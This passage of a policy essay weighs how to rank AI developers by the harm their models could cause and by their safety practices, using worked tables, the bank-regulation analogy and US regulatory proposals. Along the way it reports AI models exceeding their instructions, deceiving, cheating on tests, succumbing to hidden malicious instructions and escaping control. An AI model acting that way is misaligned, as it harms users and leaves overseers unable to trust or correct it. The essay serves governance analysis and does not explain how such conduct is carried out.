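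So a ranking of AI developers may work best if it separates how dangerous the models are from how well the developer guards against the danger, which is a slightly different division from Basel's. The register of American dams similarly separates a dam's hazard from its condition. Under this division, the $20 billion a year in the first row of the example belongs in the impact score, even though it reflects the number of attacks as well as the damage from each. The figure is hard to estimate because developers rarely offer their models to the public without safeguards, so nobody can observe how many attacks there would be. A ranking could more easily use the damage from a single severe attack, though that would leave out the number of attacks.

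### A model's own tendency to misbehave

In Gray Swan's tracker, some models go beyond their instructions more often than others, even on identical tasks. This tendency is a property of the model, like its skill at hacking, so it arguably belongs in the impact score.

A model's tendency to go beyond its instructions fits better under likelihood, because it describes how often something goes wrong. Just as the Basel Committee assumes that a bank has failed, people ranking AI developers could assume that a model has gone beyond its instructions and consider what it could then do. That depends on its abilities, the tools and systems it can reach and the number of copies running. The EU's criteria for systemic risk similarly include a model's autonomy and its access to tools but not how often it misbehaves.

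Impact can't be fully separated from the likelihood of failure here either. A model that hides what it has done gives people less time to react, so a tendency to deceive can increase the damage as well as the chance of an incident. But there are practical reasons to leave such tendencies out of the impact score. Experts dispute how well experiments on deception predict what models do in real use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge while a model is still in training, when they are hardest to assess.

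A developer whose models almost never misbehave could therefore rank first. Readers would need another source to learn how well-behaved a developer's models are.

### The small developer with a dangerous model

The most serious objection to an impact-only ranking is that, if it measures impact by revenue or users, it places a small company with a very capable model and poor safeguards near the bottom. A single customer can misuse a model, and attackers can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards, so having few customers offers little protection. This gap is larger than the one Silicon Valley Bank's failure exposed in the Basel score, because a bank with few assets can lose only a limited amount of money.

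Adding capability to the score helps, but how much depends on how the ranking combines it with size. The next table shows scores out of 100 for three invented developers. Developer R is large and has excellent models, Developer S is small with models that are nearly as good, and Developer T is fairly large with much weaker models.

| | Developer R | Developer S | Developer T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 90 | 5 | 60 |
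| Capability without safeguards | 90 | 85 | 40 |
| Rank by reach alone | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Average of the two | 90 (1st) | 45 (3rd) | 50 (2nd) |
| Higher of the two | 90 (1st) | 85 (2nd) | 60 (3rd) |

Averaging the two scores, the method Basel uses, still leaves Developer S last. Taking the higher score moves it up to second. This method is better for scoring AI developers, because a dangerous model and heavy dependence on a service can each cause a disaster on their own.

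EU and California law differ on the same point. The EU would cover Developer S for its capabilities alone. In California, Developer S would escape the strictest duties if its revenue was below $500 million, although it would still have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about its models. California's legislators included the revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies. They also wrote into the law that such companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation might then be necessary.

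CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports opponents' concern that the bill could cover too many small companies, because a small firm that adapts someone else's large open model could count as a frontier developer. Whether it should count depends on what it has done with the model. Only teaching the model to answer tax questions adds little danger, but removing its refusals and putting the result online may add considerable danger, even though most of the capability came from the original developer.

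Capability indicators also have gaps. A small, careless developer is the least likely to have tested its models properly, so the evidence is weakest for the companies the objection is about. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale or free to download, but not one that a company keeps to itself. A model's abilities can grow after the test if users give it better tools or train it further.

Ranking developers against one another can also understate danger. A model two years behind the best would score low on capability, but if it can help a novice make a biological weapon, the arrival of more capable models doesn't make it safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to their own proposal. They think large developers would still need special rules if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller companies, but admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. They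 suggest investing heavily in making essential infrastructure harder to attack. A ranking could partly address the problem by giving a minimum score to any developer whose model passes a fixed danger level, however far ahead its rivals are.

None of this would distinguish Developer S from an equally small company with an equally capable model and excellent safeguards. The Basel score doesn't distinguish careless banks from careful ones either, but a careless bank still has a supervisor, and Developer S might not.

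## Should one ranking combine impact and safety practices?

A ranking of AI developers could combine impact and safety practices in one number, but the order would depend on how much a better safety grade lowers a developer's chance of failure, which nobody has measured. Leaving safety practices out is also hard to defend, because AI developers, unlike banks, don't have to meet a common minimum safety standard.

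### Four developers under each rule

The table shows four invented developers. The impact score stands for the damage their models could do without safeguards. The grade uses the AI Safety Index's scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| | Impact score | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 400 | 2.7 |
| Developer B | 300 | 0.7 |
| Developer C | 120 | 0.3 |
| Developer D | 100 | 2.3 |

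By impact alone, the order is A, B, C, D, so the developer with the best grade comes first.

The simplest combined score is the average of impact and carelessness, both expressed as percentages. Impact is a developer's impact score divided by the highest one, and carelessness is the gap between its grade and 4.3, divided by 4.3. Developer A gets 100% for impact and (4.3 − 2.7) ÷ 4.3, or 37%, for carelessness, so its average is 69%. Developer B averages 79%, Developer C 62% and Developer D 36%, so the order is B, A, C, D.

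The equal weights are a choice, and different weights change the ranking. Developer A returns to first place if impact counts for two-thirds of the score, but falls behind Developer C if impact counts for only 40%. An average also treats carelessness as dangerous in itself, so a company with an F whose models couldn't hurt anyone would score 50, well above Developer D.

Multiplying avoids this problem, because a harmless company then scores zero however careless it is. Suppose each extra grade point divides a developer's chance of failure by r. Its expected impact is then proportional to

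combined score = impact ÷ r^grade

If r is 2, Developer A's two-point lead means it is a quarter as likely to fail as Developer B. If r is 1, the grades are unrelated to the likelihood of failure.

| Value of r | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 120 | 100 | A, B, C, D |
| 1.5 | 134 | 226 | 106 | 39 | B, A, C, D |
| 2 | 62 | 185 | 97 | 20 | B, C, A, D |
| 12 | 0.5 | 53 | 57 | 0.3 | C, B, A, D |

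Developer B ranks above Developer A once r exceeds about 1.15, which makes B a third more likely to fail than A. Anyone who thinks the grades are informative would probably accept a difference of that size. Developer C ranks above A once r exceeds about 1.65, which makes C 3.3 times as likely to fail as A. That is plausible, but nobody can show that it's true. C ranks above B only when r exceeds about 9.9.

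Existing tests don't settle the value of r. If the rates at which models cheated in Gray Swan's tests, as reported by Whitehead, were used as a proxy for the chance of failure, the gap between OpenAI's and xAI's models would put r at about 13. But Anthropic's models cheated five times as often as OpenAI's, even though Anthropic has a better grade, which would put r below 1.

A two-way grid doesn't need a value for r. For example, a supervisor could draw one line at an impact score of 200 and another at a grade of 1.5.

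| | Grade above 1.5 | Grade below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact above 200 | Developer A: regular inspections | Developer B: no new releases until it fixes its faults |
| Impact below 200 | Developer D: routine reports | Developer C: closer watch |

The supervisor could put the impact line anywhere between 120 and 300, and the grade line anywhere between 0.7 and 2.3, without moving any of the four developers into a different group. Small errors therefore matter only for developers close to a line. But the supervisor still has to decide whether Developer A or Developer C needs more attention.

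In the tiered design, Developers A and B are both in the upper tier and have the same minimum duties, such as a yearly outside audit. Developers C and D have lighter duties. Inspectors spend more time at B than at A, and more at C than at D. If Developer A's grade fell to 0.7, its minimum duties would stay the same but it would get more inspections.

### Should good grades earn relief?

Suppose a law used the multiplied score, with r at 2, and applied its strictest duties to every developer scoring above 80. Those duties would cover Developers B and C but not Developer A, which could do the most damage. Developer A could then drop some of the precautions that had earned its grade. This is a realistic worry, because the four top-graded companies in the AI Safety Index have all weakened earlier promises to pause.

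*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different way to reward good practice. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when customers misused their models. Several certifiers could compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing to be the most lenient.

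Under this plan, a developer accepts oversight and gets relief from lawsuits if it is assessed well. This is safer than exempting the developer from oversight. But if a certifier mistakenly approved a careless developer, victims would lose a claim against it, and it would have less reason than before to prevent misuse. The plan therefore also depends on someone being able to tell which developers are careful.

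This is difficult partly because a company can often improve what it discloses faster than it can improve its safety. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, as Exame reported, before falling in 2025. The companies' safety is unlikely to have improved as quickly as their scores did. If Developer B raised its grade from 0.7 to 1.7 just by publishing better documents, its combined score at r = 2 would halve to 92 and it would drop below Developer C.

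Raters could rely more on tests than on documents, but tests also have problems, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Models eventually score so well on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. A certificate for one version of a model is also weak evidence about the next. Nguyen and her co-authors propose certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a model's result on a particular day.

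A single grade can also mix matters that readers would want to judge separately. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 Index even though the reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements". Readers who care mostly about military use could not learn of this criticism from the overall grade, and a score that also included impact would hide it further.

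Judgments about safety practices also give officials more room to favour or punish a company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of intervention less transparent and less accountable than ordinary regulation. If a safety grade determined a company's legal duties, officials could pressure the company by lowering its grade. Figures for revenue or computing power would be harder to manipulate.

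Nobody has validated the grades, as critics of combining the measures point out, or a measure of impact for AI developers. An impact score that is too low could leave a dangerous company unregulated, as could a grade that is too high. Combining the measures is worse because the errors can multiply. If the impact score and the estimated likelihood could each be twice the true figure, their product could be four times too high.

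### Developers have no common safety floor

The Basel Committee can leave likelihood out of its score because other rules limit how likely a bank is to fail. American AI laws do much less to limit that likelihood for developers. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, while Illinois goes slightly further by requiring outside audits.

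At the federal level there is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It has four parts, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unauthorised access to computer systems.
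- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
- An outside auditor who checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board that reviews the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that the accord's commitments don't seem to go much beyond what the companies had already promised, although the text leaves open turning them into law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed on 3 December to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These may become the first version of a common minimum standard for the six companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which the AI Safety Index also grades, did not sign.

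Congress could set stronger minimum safety requirements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal standards. None had become law by early December. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later.

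Defenders of an impact-only ranking can reply that the lack of a minimum safety standard is a reason to create one. Once every developer has to meet that standard, the ranking can ignore safety practices, as the Basel score does. This is a good long-term answer, but until the standard exists, the ranking would not show readers that Developer B might be several times as likely to fail as Developer A.

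Developers' chances of failure may differ widely. On Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded 41 times as often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%) as against Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%). The impact scores of the four invented developers differ by a factor of only four. If real companies' chances of failure varied ten times as much as the damage they could do, a ranking by impact would be a poor guide to where harm was most likely. But the test results don't show that Nvidia is 41 times as likely as Google to cause a disaster. They are for individual models facing one kind of attack, and Nemotron's weights are public, so its users may add their own safeguards.

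In an impact-only ranking, developers also get no credit for safety practices. Developer A could spend a billion dollars on safeguards and still rank first. It could move down only by making its models less dangerous or by reducing people's dependence on them. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that publishing safety results will encourage companies to compete on safety. Customers would need to see those results, but they don't have to be part of an impact score. A separate safety rating would show a company more clearly what it had to improve.

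### Letting impact set the required level of safety

Bank regulators use the damage a bank's failure would cause to decide how low its probability of default must be, then require enough capital to reach that level. A similar system for AI developers would use the impact score to decide how safe a developer must be, and the safety-practice rating to judge whether it is safe enough.

Suppose regulators accept the risk from a developer with an impact score of 100 and a grade of 2.0. For every developer to have the same expected impact,

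required grade = 2.0 + ln(impact ÷ 100) ÷ ln r

Each doubling of impact raises the required grade by one point if r is 2, or by half a point if r is 4.

| | Actual grade | Required grade if r = 2 | Required grade if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Developer B | 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Developer C | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Developer D | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Developer A has the best grade but doesn't meet its requirement, while Developer D meets its own with a lower grade because its failure would do less damage. Developer A can't use its good grade to avoid the requirement, since the grade doesn't affect its impact score.

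The system still depends on r. If r were 1.5, Developer A would need a grade of 5.4, which is above the top of the scale, so it could not meet the requirement without reducing the damage its models could do. Ranking developers by how far they fall short of the required grade would also give the same order as the multiplied score. With r at 2, Developer B falls short by 2.9 points, C by 2.0 and A by 1.3.

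Regulators could avoid estimating r by setting the required grades by judgment, as the Basel Committee partly did with capital surcharges. For instance, they could require a 3.0 from every developer with an impact score above 200 and a 2.0 from the rest. This rule would be simple, but nobody could show that 3.0 was high enough. It may be better to require specific precautions from high-impact developers, such as strong protection for model weights and outside testing before any internal use. Inspectors can check these directly, without turning them into a grade.

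Bank regulators have four advantages that make this approach easier for them:

- **A general safeguard.** Capital absorbs losses whatever caused them. An AI developer needs different precautions against different failures, and better refusals won't stop a thief from copying the weights.
- **Data on failures.** For banks that aren't systemically important, regulators can estimate both PD and damage directly from past failures, as Jiron and colleagues note. AI developers have no comparable record of disasters.
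- **An accepted level of risk.** For banks, the reference bank's expected impact sets this level. No government has said what yearly chance of an AI disaster it would accept.
- **A supervisor with legal powers.** Bank examiners can inspect a bank's records and order it to raise capital. Most AI developers can still refuse to show outsiders what they need to see.

The last of these is the easiest for a new law to provide. Inspectors could also start collecting comparable data on smaller failures, which might eventually give an estimate of r.

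### Which design fits which use

The three uses of a ranking require different information, so the same design need not serve all of them.

| Use | Suitable design | Result for the four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who bears duties | Impact alone | A and B have the strictest duties |
| Dividing up supervision | Tiers or a two-way grid | B gets the most attention |
| Informing the public | Impact and practice in separate columns | Readers can see that A is fairly careful and B is not |

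Several American proposals use size or computing power to decide which AI developers have duties. Anthropic's framework for federal regulation would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a charter system, based on the one for national banks, in which Congress would have to approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A company's market value is a rough measure of the harm it could do, but none of these thresholds depends on how good a company's safety practices are.

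A supervisor assigning inspectors needs both measures, but rough ones are enough because the supervisor can move the inspectors if a grade turns out to be wrong. Removing a company's duties and later restoring them would be slower, and the company might do harm in the meantime.

The public can answer more questions with separate columns than with a combined score. A hospital choosing a supplier may care mainly about reliability and good practice, while a legislator may want to know which companies could cause the worst disaster. A multiplied score would be suitable for setting an insurance premium or a fee based on expected harm, but only with a credible estimate of r.

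### Who could rate the likelihood of failure?

Outside raters such as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI already publish grades without needing a new law, but they have little access to what happens inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for regulation. In September 2026 it signed a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that called for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. That doesn't make its grades wrong, but a company facing legal duties because of a poor grade could object that the institute isn't impartial.

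Auditors can see more. The Illinois law gives them a formal role, and California will soon start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported that Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for every leading developer, says more powerful models are harder to oversee. Auditors may therefore need better tools as well as better access.

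An audit may also measure something different from a rating. Suppose Developer B promises to run three safety tests and runs all three, while Developer A promises 30 and runs 28. An auditor who only checks whether a company kept its promises would give B a clean report and criticise A. To compare companies, auditors need a common standard. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the accord's signatories have stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls and plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies that write their own standards have an interest in making them easy to meet.

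Another conflict of interest arises when companies pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and Nguyen and her co-authors consider this the closest parallel to AI companies funding their evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours, but the companies could still pay them. Nguyen and her co-authors would keep industry money away from decisions about what counts as safe. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and her co-authors would also tie funding to access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

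Government evaluators wouldn't depend on AI developers for their income, and they could give every developer the same tests. But the government may struggle to hire them, because skilled AI engineers earn about $1 million a year. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside developers to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations instead.

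### An industry body on the FINRA model

Another candidate is an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) sees the idea as an attempt at a middle way between free markets and direct controls such as nationalisation.

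The debate grew rapidly in July 2026, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a plan for an industry-funded body under federal oversight. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to test for dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the plan, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. Days later, news emerged that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

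The White House was reportedly still considering the idea in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). At the start of December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described it as one of several ideas people had floated. They add that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, set up on 4 October, is due to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report could revive the plan, but the three main bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department.

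Thomas (2026), who first proposed such a body in April, gives the most detailed design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Any American developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The body's staff would examine how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests even if its developer used it only internally, so the rules would cover systems like those that attacked Hugging Face. The body might require extra testing of a borderline model or stricter monitoring of a repeat offender.

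Thomas's plan works much like the tiered design, though he doesn't propose a ranking. Computing power determines who must follow the rules, and a member's conduct affects how closely the staff watch it. The examinations could also produce the comparable evidence on safety practices that outside raters lack.

An industry body might be lenient with its members. Thomas would guard against this in several ways:

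- Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.
- A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so neither could fill the board with its allies.
- Money would come from a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget.
- A government supervisor would approve the rules and could write its own if the body failed to act. It could also enforce rules directly against members.

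He adds that developers want someone to scrutinise their rivals, so at least one member will usually favour enforcing a given rule. That seems less certain when a rule is expensive for all the developers. The charge on computing power isn't fully independent of the industry either, since Amazon both sells computing power and develops models. Nguyen and her co-authors warn that the independent members' interests can shift over time until the board pays less attention to the public's priorities.

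Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and by the SEC. They also cite Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. An AI body without a strong law and a capable supervisor would be even weaker. Thomas agrees that a full version of such a body needs legislation, but he thinks the president could first sponsor a voluntary one. The government could then buy only from developers that followed the body's standards.

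### What to publish and what to keep confidential

A published rating could start a run on a bank, but AI developers have no depositors whose withdrawals could make them fail within days. Customers might leave a developer with a poor grade, but that would give it a reason to improve. The argument for keeping the grade itself secret is therefore weaker for AI developers than for banks.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the evidence behind the grade than for the grade itself. A report explaining how testers got past Developer C's safeguards would help criminals do the same. An evaluation body would also hold secrets from every leading developer, making it a prime target for spies. Nguyen and her co-authors recommend three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

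Too much secrecy would make the ratings hard to trust. If a FINRA-style body published only letter grades, outsiders could not tell whether it had been lenient with a powerful member. The Washington Examiner has published a complaint that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable. Secrecy also makes it easier for companies to keep quiet about failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation says in its letter that companies have not been fully open about models they lost control of.

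A rating body could publish each developer's impact tier, its grades for separate kinds of precaution, the main reasons for them and the date of the assessment. It could withhold details that would help an attacker until the developer had fixed the fault or a deadline had passed, so that a slow developer couldn't keep them secret indefinitely. Some findings, such as a method for making a weapon, would have to stay secret permanently. The supervisor would need full access to those findings so that someone outside the rating body could check the grade.
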